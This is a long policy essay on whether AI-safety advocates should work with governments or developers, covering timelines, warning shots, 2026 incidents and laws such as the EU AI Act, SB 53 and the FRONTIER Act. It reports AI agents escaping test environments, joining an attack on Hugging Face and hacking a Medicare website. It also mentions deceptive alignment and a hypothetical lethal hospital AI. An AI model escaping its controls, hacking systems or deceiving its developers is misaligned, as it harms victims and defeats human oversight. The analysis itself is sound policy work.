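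Another check is to work through the intermediate steps. Suppose an organisation's help raises the chance that a ministry will question developers about their internal use of AI from 10% to 25%. For that help to raise the chance of Plan A by 0.1 percentage points, the ministry's questions would have to raise it by about 0.7 points. It is hard to believe that a questionnaire in a middle-sized country would have that much effect. A US decision to inspect data centres would be a more plausible way to achieve it, but the organisation would be unlikely to change the odds of that decision by 15 points.

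Political will might also rise without much help from advocates, as AI becomes more capable and more frightening. In that case, it might be better to prepare ways to verify an agreement. Segerie expects political will to rise too slowly on its own, and thinks existing verification methods are good enough to start with. An organisation that is unsure could do something useful either way, such as teaching officials how inspections would work.

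### How neglected the work is

The first few people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the last few, so having few advocates is a reason to expect a larger Δp from adding one. In 2025, Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy estimated that AI governance in the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. Segerie would prefer between one and three advocates per researcher.

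The figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest, because they depend on judgements such as whether a researcher who spends a day each week briefing congressional staff is partly an advocate. The person making those judgements ran an advocacy organisation that was short of money. The count also covers only one country. Its main limitation is that it compares advocates with researchers, so a funder can't use it to decide whether the next person should go to a ministry or a company. The funder would also need to know how many people are trying to change each developer's behaviour, and Shlegeris's argument suggests that some developers have very few.

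The comparison with climate change is even looser. By the UN climate conference in 2025, 3,907 non-governmental organisations had observer status, and one network of climate groups had more than 2,500 members in over 150 countries. McAleese counted about 45 organisations working on AI safety governance in 2025, excluding technical research, so the climate observers outnumber them by almost 90 to one. But the observers include industry associations and many groups for which climate is a minor concern, while the AI count includes only specialised organisations. The environmental movement has also had more than 50 years to grow. Segerie acknowledges these problems and thinks the gap would still be enormous after a large adjustment for them, which is probably true. But a large movement can still get slow results, so the gap is weak evidence of what another AI organisation would achieve.

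Narrower counts are more useful for deciding where to work. Segerie knows of fewer than five core AI safety organisations that spend any time on the United Nations, and he guesses that about five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about these risks. His team searched the 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI and found that under 1% discussed human extinction or permanent loss of power. A commenter pointed out that about 7% raised concerns about loss of control. Even by the larger figure, more than nine in ten submissions don't mention the problem, so a good submission about it would stand out. These counts don't show whether anyone with power reads the submissions.

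An organisation should also check claims that others already cover an institution. Segerie has sometimes found that "covered" meant one person had given one talk there in 2023. He asks funders not to reject a project just because another group is doing something similar, since officials take a message more seriously when they hear it from several independent sources. If he is right, the second or third group could achieve more than the first, whereas the usual reasoning about neglected work assumes that each additional group achieves less. But a tenth group with the same message would probably only take up officials' time.

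### How engagement could do harm

H in the formula could outweigh everything else. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, takes the possibility of superintelligence fairly seriously, but fears that governments will act before they understand it and leave behind a bad framework that later governments find hard to change. According to Segerie, Ball thinks light regulation is safer because he considers the US government incompetent and self-serving, and he would need to be much more confident in the danger before he supported intervention.

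Segerie answers that their real disagreement is about the size of the risk. He argues that if the chance of a takeover is about one in two, doing nothing is far more dangerous than bad rules. Suppose, for example, that a campaign raises the probability of a better regime by 0.1 percentage points but has a 1% chance of locking in a bad rule, which would be as harmful as one extra percentage point of catastrophic risk. The expected harm is equivalent to 0.01 points of risk. With Greenblatt's original figures, the campaign removes 0.038 points of risk, so it is clearly worthwhile. Someone who thinks the better regime would only reduce the risk from 5% to 1% would estimate a benefit of 0.004 points and should oppose the campaign.

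But this reply works only for harms that don't depend on how dangerous AI is, such as lost economic growth or an overbearing bureaucracy. A bad rule might also make a takeover more likely, for example by requiring companies to train their models to look safe. In that case, a higher estimate of the risk increases both the benefit of a good rule and the harm of a bad one, so the case for engagement depends on whether governments are likely to choose well.

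People who fear lock-in but think a good agreement would soon collapse should ask why a bad rule wouldn't. The controls on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, and the Biden administration's chip rule didn't survive either. Still, some bad rules may last longer than good ones, because large companies have a reason to lobby for the repeal of rules that constrain them and to defend useless rules that keep out their competitors. Since existing policy is usually easier to defend than to change, Ball's worry seems most justified for rules that the biggest developers like.

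Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has a different worry. People who learn that AI could be extremely powerful but have nothing concrete to do about it can end up making the problem worse, for instance by racing or founding another AI company. OpenAI, whose founders were worried about the dangers of AI, is the best-known example. A security official who hears that superintelligence could decide the balance of power may likewise conclude that his country should build it first.

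Greenblatt's figures give a rough idea of how much racing would cancel out a campaign's benefit. Moving 0.1 points of probability from D to A removes 0.038 points of risk. If the same campaign also moves about 0.13 points from D to E, because some listeners decide to race and abandon caution, it achieves nothing overall. With the later estimate for Plan A, a shift of less than 0.09 points towards E is enough to cancel the benefit. A higher estimate of the danger doesn't answer this objection, because racing increases the same risk that the campaign is meant to reduce.

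Segerie partly agrees with Ngo and thinks the main mistake is to raise awareness without asking for anything specific. He says advocates can now make clear requests, such as support for enforcing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models and several American state laws. Such requests should help with a regulator that enforces these rules, but less with security agencies, which can ignore the request and draw their own conclusions from the warning.

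Segerie responds to the fear that advocacy will make AI a partisan issue by arguing that AI policy is already partisan and flawed. That lowers the expected harm, because advocates can't be blamed for what has already happened, but a flawed policy can still get worse. Segerie would like to fund research that might prove him wrong, including on whether a takeover by a small group of humans would be worse than one by AI. If it would, a programme that gave a government exclusive control of the most powerful systems could do more harm than good, even if it reduced the risk of an AI takeover.

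### When each route wins

Suppose that Plan C carries a 30% risk, both regimes last, neither programme does any harm, and Greenblatt's first figures are right. Engagement with governments is then worth more than work on companies as long as it moves at least two-fifths as much probability per dollar. That is most plausible when the request would put a company at a serious disadvantage unless its rivals had to comply too, and when the organisation can reach officials with the power to make them comply. It is also more plausible when the leading developers are only weeks apart, because Plan C then has no lead to use.

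Short timelines strengthen the case for engaging companies. Kokotajlo's median estimate in the 80,000 Hours interview is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, while the AI 2040 scenario depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029. Anyone who shares his estimate should put a good deal of effort into people who can change what a company does next month. Someone who expects another ten years has time to build relationships with officials, and can expect more of that work to produce results before the critical decisions.

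Work inside companies is also worth more than engaging governments where a developer has few or no careful staff, or where its leaders already want to take a precaution and lack only a practical way to do it. This is true in more cases if one expects governments to treat a warning about AI mainly as a reason to race. Even then, an organisation can help a regulator that already has a legal duty to reduce the risk, while avoiding agencies whose job is to compete.

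If nobody yet knows what to ask a government or company to do about a particular danger, research comes first. Segerie accepts this for open questions, such as whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally.

People's skills can easily matter more than a break-even ratio of two or three. A former diplomat whom ministers already trust may raise the probability of a good outcome ten times as much in a foreign ministry as she would at an AI company. The reverse may hold for an engineer who can build a monitoring system that a developer would adopt. For most people, this difference in fit is larger than the difference between 7% and 19%, and they know far more about it.

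## Choosing the moment to engage

A lobbying campaign in Washington can easily take more than four years, so someone who expects the decisive events in AI within two years has little reason to start one, unless something makes governments move faster than usual. The value of engagement depends on how much time is left and whether officials become interested in that time.

### How much time is left

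In *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022), a post written with Amber Dawn Ace, Siméon Campos argued that the choice between working with governments and companies should depend on when one expects AGI. He gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI came before 2030. Strong measures, such as requiring developers to keep their most advanced models confined and cut off from outside networks during training, would first need public support, which he thought would probably take more than seven years to win in the United States. He preferred to focus on companies in that case because fewer than 15 were in a position to build AGI by then. If AGI came after 2030, he was 65% confident that working with national governments would be more promising.

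One commenter replied that governments could change their minds quickly if AI systems became much more autonomous or if some were seen to seek power. The commenter argued that unless the final step to AGI took only weeks, governments would matter just before it and would need advisers already in place. Haydn Belfield, another commenter, compared AI with cyber weapons. People in the late 1990s expected the private sector to lead there too, but states went on to direct the largest attacks. Campos agreed that governments might get involved, but worried that they would pay companies to go faster. He doubted that they would pass strong rules, because governments tend to do the least that will satisfy people on subjects that many voters are watching.

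Events since then give both sides some support. The US government forced Fable 5 off the market three days after its release, which is evidence against the view that governments need years of persuasion. But that order covered only access to a finished model. It did nothing to confine models during development, and the Hugging Face attack a month later began when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment.

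Forecasts of the time left still differ by decades. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. The survey's demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, explains part of the gap.

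With so much disagreement about when AGI will arrive, planning for a single date is risky. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody has enough evidence to identify the date and that plans should reflect this. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each possible date by its probability and by how much one's effort could achieve in that case. Suppose a programme with a ministry does one unit of good if AGI comes before 2030 and four if it comes later, while a programme with a developer does three units and one. If the chance of early arrival is 30%, the ministry programme is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 units and the developer programme 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. The developer programme is worth more only if the chance of early arrival is above 60%. The units are invented, but they show how someone could take the possibility of AGI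 by 2029 seriously and still spend most of her time on officials.

Campos accepted that large funders should spread their money over the whole range of dates. He thought this was too much for an individual or a small organisation, which should choose a year and try to finish its part of the work by then. He also leaned towards not publicising AGI risk if time was short, because governments might hear only that AI was powerful and join the race. He made an exception if governments were already discussing AGI. They now are, so his worry is no longer much of a reason to stay quiet.

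### When governments are not interested

Political interest in AI safety can fall as well as rise. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. By early 2025, when Paris hosted the next summit in the series, it was called the AI Action Summit, and the US vice president, JD Vance, said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Jess Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, sets out three things to do in such a period in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*.

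An organisation can try to raise interest either by taking better arguments to decision-makers, as ControlAI has done in briefing British lawmakers, or by informing the public so that it presses them. Both approaches assume that people would care more if they knew more, which Whittlestone considers reasonable only up to a point. Another briefing won't change the priorities of a minister who already understands the danger and still puts investment first.

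It can also take the level of interest as fixed and look for policies that reduce AI risk while serving some other goal. Using AI to develop vaccines faster would appeal to a ministry that wants economic growth, and it would help against a pathogen designed with AI. Whittlestone insists that the other benefit must be real, since an adviser who invents one is deceiving officials. But many important measures have no such benefit. A growth ministry, for example, has no reason of its own to want a developer to train its next model more slowly.

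Finally, it can prepare for the next rise in interest, for instance by drafting regulation that has no chance of passing today. But nobody knows what will revive interest, so the draft may address the wrong problem or outdated technology. Dafoe's warning about blueprints written years ahead applies here. A funder may also wait a long time to see any results.

Whittlestone would like people to do all of this at once, but says any single organisation would be unlikely to manage it. A group with trusted contacts in a growth or health ministry is probably best placed to find policies with two benefits, and can leave the public campaign to others.

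### Whether to wait for a warning shot

A warning shot is an incident that reveals a danger before it causes irreversible harm. Waiting for one before engaging governments has some advantages. Plane crashes led to many of the rules that make flying safe, and the Three Mile Island accident did the same for nuclear power. After an incident, the subject is already in the news, so an adviser does not have to persuade a sceptical official to make time for it. An organisation that waits also saves money and avoids a reputation for raising false alarms.

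Holly Elmore, founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier development, thinks it is a fantasy to expect an AI incident alone to change minds. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she argues that an incident does so only if people already know that such an event would mean AI is dangerous, recognise it quickly when it comes, and can see what to do next.

She imagines an AI that controls intensive care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it has calculated that this minimises cost and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty software update. Relatives of one victim suspect murder. By the time investigators establish the cause, most people have lost interest or settled on another explanation. She also gives a real example. AI safety researchers used to agree that deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to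 share its developers' aims, would be a reason to stop. When an Anthropic experiment produced something like it, experts argued about whether it was what they had meant, and the opportunity to act passed.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis, adds the conditions that people blame AI for the harm and respond by wanting less AI development. A pandemic would probably not meet the first condition. Scientists still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from, and showing that a chatbot had helped would be harder still. COVID-19 also killed at least 15 million people without prompting much preparation for the next pandemic. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid would be easier to trace, but the obvious response would be to buy AI for defence.

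Officials might also draw the wrong lesson from a clear disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book against building superintelligence, expects that such a disaster would come from a system much weaker than the superintelligence the book warns about. Officials could fix that system and believe they had solved the problem. Early and ambiguous cases can also dull people's reactions. Chatbots trained on human writing claimed to have feelings long before anyone had good reason to believe them, and *The Lemoine Effect*, from the same website, describes how companies and governments get used to ignoring a line once it has been crossed too early.

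*Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, is more hopeful that politicians will act before a disaster. With most technologies, they could wait for one because they would probably survive it. A single AI incident could kill everyone, and politicians who understand this will want to act beforehand. Smaller incidents, or even public statements, might then be enough to prompt them. But somebody must first explain the danger to them, so this is not a reason to wait before engaging them.

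A commenter on Elmore's essay pointed out that an organisation should still behave differently if it expects interest to come in bursts, by keeping finished proposals in reserve, protecting its credibility, and building relationships without pressing for immediate change. Elmore agreed, but said that somebody also has to do the slow work of persuasion between bursts.

### Three incidents in 2026

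The first of these events was a new capability rather than an accident. In spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials because of what it could do in a cyberattack. In June the US government invited developers to submit models for review and briefly restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it did not introduce licensing.

It is not clear that Mythos Preview led to both steps. The restrictions followed the jailbreak of Fable 5, a later model, and Anthropic had itself worked with officials on the review scheme. The attention also stayed mostly on cyberattacks, and some European officials wondered whether Mythos was just hype.

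On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken part in that month's attack on Hugging Face. Ten days later, dozens of groups asked Congress to investigate (FedScoop, *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the attack when they introduced a bipartisan bill requiring developers to build "kill switches" into their models. On 3 September, two other representatives introduced a bipartisan bill to set security standards for AI agents (Sabin 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Senator Hawley opened an inquiry on 9 September and held a hearing three weeks later. Sam Altman declined to appear, and senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Neither bill became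 law within three months of the attack.

Hawley's inquiry came 50 days after OpenAI's disclosure but only one day after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that lawmakers appeared to be responding to Coxon as well. Hawley cited "new, disturbing evidence" about the attack, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. He and Senator Blumenthal had already introduced a bill on loss of control, so the attack may have given him an occasion to pursue an existing interest.

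In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI discovered the break-in in August and reported it on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public two weeks later. His government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in October.

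On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* lists a new regulator, compulsory incident reports and possibly a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. These were still promises, and 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare* notes that some of the recommendations need more study before they can become law. The police had not opened an investigation, and the government did not expect OpenAI to face any penalty.

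The intrusion probably did more to shape the contents of Australia's law, especially the reporting duty, than to bring about the decision to have one. Australia had dropped its plans for mandatory rules on high-risk AI in December 2025, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, but the government changed direction before it knew about the intrusion. It created an Office of AI in July 2026 to oversee national standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes ministers calling for tighter regulation before the news broke. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, said that the intrusion confirmed the government's existing priorities, according to The Insider's *Австралия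 ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

Officials didn't immediately see it as a reason for new rules either. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November. Staff first rated the incident as low impact, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September said it had no regulatory implications. The briefing also warned of media interest, because OpenAI's other incidents were already in the news. Without the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare intrusion might have remained a problem for one agency's cybersecurity team.

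The intrusion did far less damage than the Hugging Face attack but led to firmer commitments. Elmore's last condition may explain part of this. OpenAI had taken weeks to tell anyone, so compulsory reporting was an obvious next step, and OpenAI told the Australian parliament that it would welcome this. After the Hugging Face attack, members of the US Congress proposed kill switches, standards for agents, liability for damage, and more money for the federal testing centre, while Senator Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. But Australia also had a law in preparation and a government that wanted to pass it, whereas Trump opposed binding rules. Three incidents are too few to show how much each explanation matters.

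### What has to exist beforehand

Albanese's government accepted its review's recommendations 47 days after he disclosed the intrusion, and the US order against Fable 5 came much faster still. An organisation that waits until a policy window opens to start writing, finding contacts and consulting allies will usually be too late.

A group that engages officials needs draft text that fits a law or standard they are already working on. For a duty to report incidents, the text has to specify what counts as an incident, who reports it, to which office and how soon. Australia already had a model for the deadline. Recent laws there give firms 72 hours to disclose an intrusion into their own systems, according to TimesLIVE. But when the government announced the new duty in November, it had not yet set the deadline for AI incidents. A group that had tested a specific deadline and could give reasons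 for it could have been useful then. The draft text needs revising every few months, because a definition written for chatbots may not cover an agent that breaks into a website.

Anyone engaging a government on AI risk needs contacts beyond its AI office. In the Medicare case, cybersecurity staff and advisers to the minister for government services handled the first week. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the intrusion nine days after OpenAI's email, when a minister's adviser realised that people would ask when the institute had been told. Someone who knew only the institute's staff could not have reached the officials deciding how serious the incident was.

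Allied groups also need to agree in advance on one request and on the kinds of event that would justify it. Publishing the agreement with a date makes it harder for anyone to accuse them later of exploiting the news, and for their own experts to start arguing about definitions. The groups can run a simple test of their preparation by picking a recent incident and seeing whether they could get one agreed page to the right official by the next morning.

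## Choosing among national bodies

An organisation with a finished proposal still has to decide which official should receive it. It helps to ask whether the official's institution has authority over frontier developers and can enforce its decisions, how many people share the decision, and how long they will stay in their posts.

Few bodies do well on all four. Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the best testers in any government, but it can't order a developer to change anything. The US Commerce Department got Fable 5 off the market within three days of its release, but the president can replace the department's leaders at any time. California's legislature has 120 members, so no single member can promise a result. Yet several leading developers have their headquarters in the state, and its laws can stay in force after everyone who voted for them has left office.

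### Executive or legislature

In France, Segerie would rather talk to the two or three people in the executive who matter than try to persuade parliament. He thinks a well-briefed adviser in a minister's office is worth far more than a well-briefed member of parliament chosen at random. The EU's AI Act already settles much of what French legislators could have decided about AI. Voters also elect the president directly, the president appoints the prime minister, and the French AI decisions he considers important came from the executive.

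Briefing a majority of the National Assembly, 289 of its 577 members, would take 867 hours at three hours each. Giving three advisers ten hours each would take only 30 hours, which supports Segerie's case. But most members vote with their party, so an advocate rarely has to persuade 289 people one by one. Segerie also thinks a few interested members can help by signing open letters, asking questions in committee and giving ministers political cover. If he had three times the staff, he would assign a third of them to parliament.

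British ministers come from parliament and can lose office if their own MPs turn against them. A backbencher who takes an interest in AI this year may be running a department in two years, which is part of the reason for ControlAI's briefings. Byrne and his fellow MPs published their report before Burnham's warning, which is some evidence that backbenchers matter, though others were also pressing Burnham.

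Segerie concedes that executive access is fragile because it depends on who currently works in the minister's office and can disappear on election day. He says work with legislators and the public is slower but survives a hostile government better. France is due to elect a president in spring 2027, so an organisation's contacts at the Élysée may last only a few more months.

The choice of contact therefore depends heavily on when the decision will be made. Suppose a trusted adviser gives an organisation a 20% chance of getting a measure adopted while he is in post, and a group of friendly legislators gives it an 8% chance while they hold their seats. Before the election, the adviser is the better contact. If the decision comes afterwards, and he has a 25% chance of keeping his job while the legislators have an 80% chance of keeping their seats, the chance of success falls to 5% through the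 adviser and 6.4% through the legislators.

An organisation can reduce this risk by getting to know permanent civil servants, who usually stay when ministers leave, and the opposition's advisers, who may be in office next year. It can also try to get an official's commitments into a published text before she leaves.

### What the EU can compel

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

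The AI Office can begin by demanding documents and information from a model's provider. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that if this isn't enough, the office can evaluate the model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million.

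So far the office has mostly asked questions. In late August it asked some of the most advanced developers about security, external testing and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 other companies about copyright and training data. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their escaped agents, including how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

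Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she said companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. A reporting duty is of limited use in such cases, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. She added that formal investigations were possible.

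Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because the agents escaped during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, say that current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. The Commission rejects this. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. A company could challenge that reading in court, and even if the Commission won, it would be acting after the escape.

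Segerie believes that purely internal deployment also falls outside the Act. If he is right, a developer could use its most capable model for its own research for months before the AI Office had any say. The Act also excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*), so a company can't exempt a civilian product merely by also selling it to an army. But Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. Anyone worried about autonomous weapons needs to approach a defence ministry instead.

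Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The office may also lack the staff and access to use its powers well. It employs about 125 people, and the office took months to get Anthropic's Mythos for testing after the US export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* An EU official admitted that this could happen again. Segerie thinks enforcement will depend on the office's competence, the political will of the Commission department above it, and the commissioner's readiness to fine American companies during a geopolitical crisis. Advocates who want a fine therefore need to persuade people well above the technical staff. In November, Segerie's organisation and two others asked the EU's national leaders to support full enforcement and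 build the capacity to check companies' claims about themselves.

A researcher with evidence about a particular model can reach the AI Office in other ways. The office has a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a channel for businesses that build on someone else's model. It also takes advice from a panel of 60 independent experts, who are easier to reach than a commissioner. According to Punto Informatico, the office followed the panel's advice when it sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's term runs until late 2029, so contacts there may last longer than those in most national governments.

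The EU has extended its rules since October, but not for frontier developers. A ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. A company that breaks it can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That is more than double the maximum rate for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models.

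### How California passed SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress.

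That August, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and criminal penalties for false statements to it. He also limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and both chambers passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

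Newsom also asked three experts what to do instead: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. In its final report in June 2025, their working group favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation.

Wiener had already started again with SB 53, which at first dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added transparency duties that drew on the experts' report. Encode and Economic Security California sponsored the new bill with the Secure AI Project. Before the final votes in September, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

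| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of such harm | No power to block it |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement |
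| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power for training, and 30% for later violations | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their frameworks must explain how they assess catastrophic risk, protect model weights and respond to incidents. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and the law protects staff who do so.

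The most unusual duty requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, by default every three months. No outsider could easily get this information before. But developers write these summaries themselves, and the office can't stop them from using the models.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent hacking another company without injuring anyone might therefore not qualify. An advocate could ask California to widen the definition, which would take much less political will than reviving SB 1047.

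The case supports working with legislators, up to a point. Segerie, who says he has no experience in the United States, cites Wiener as an example of a single legislator who was worth reaching. But the legislature passed both bills, and only the one that met the governor's objections became law. Advocates in a similar position should find out early what the executive would sign and whose advice it trusts.

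SB 53 also mainly requires things that the more careful companies already did, such as publishing a safety framework. The law therefore probably has a modest effect on those companies, though they now face a penalty if they break their published promises, and less willing rivals must publish promises too. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

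New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers may soon have to send the same report to both states, so an organisation could usefully help officials in the two states agree on a common form.

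Two California bills from 2025 address the missing audits. SB 813 would let private bodies certify AI developers, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself in court. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and meet rules on independence. Certification could persuade companies to accept outside checks without a mandate, but if certifiers compete for customers, the least demanding one may attract the most business. Rules on independence would help prevent that.

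### Washington

The federal government has no general law for frontier developers, but President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It is voluntary, but Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. That could matter if someone sues a developer for negligence.

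The accord became more definite on 3 December, when officials met the companies and set dates. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are also to have minimum standards for their internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An expert who knows what an auditor should look for therefore has less than two months to influence the first standards, and should talk to the companies as well as the White House.

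The administration has also tried to stop states from writing their own AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. The Federal Trade Commission later proposed a policy statement saying that certain state laws must give way where they conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law.

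Political pressure has achieved more. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House told the majority leader there in February that the bill was "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, has since won a state senate seat by beating an incumbent from his own party, and he plans to bring the bill back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). State legislators can evidently survive a dispute with the White House, but advocates should expect such a dispute.

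Congress could override state laws, and the most important bill to follow is the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues from both parties introduced it in July. That version combined audits and incident reporting for the most advanced developers with a ban on new state duties in the same areas. Such a ban could block Illinois's SB 315 and other state efforts to put duties on frontier developers. It might not affect AB 1405, because that bill's duties fall on auditors.

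On 19 November the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed changing it to override only weaker state laws and keep stricter ones in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that her version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. No other proposal in Congress comes as close to regulating the internal uses of AI that existing laws barely cover. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

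The Democrats, Trahan's party, won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can hold hearings and issue subpoenas from January, but they don't have enough votes to pass a law the president opposes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 if everyone votes. For an override, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. An advocate who wants a federal statute before 2029 therefore needs to win over Republicans or the president. One place to look for Republican allies is the House's new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to respond quickly to incidents.

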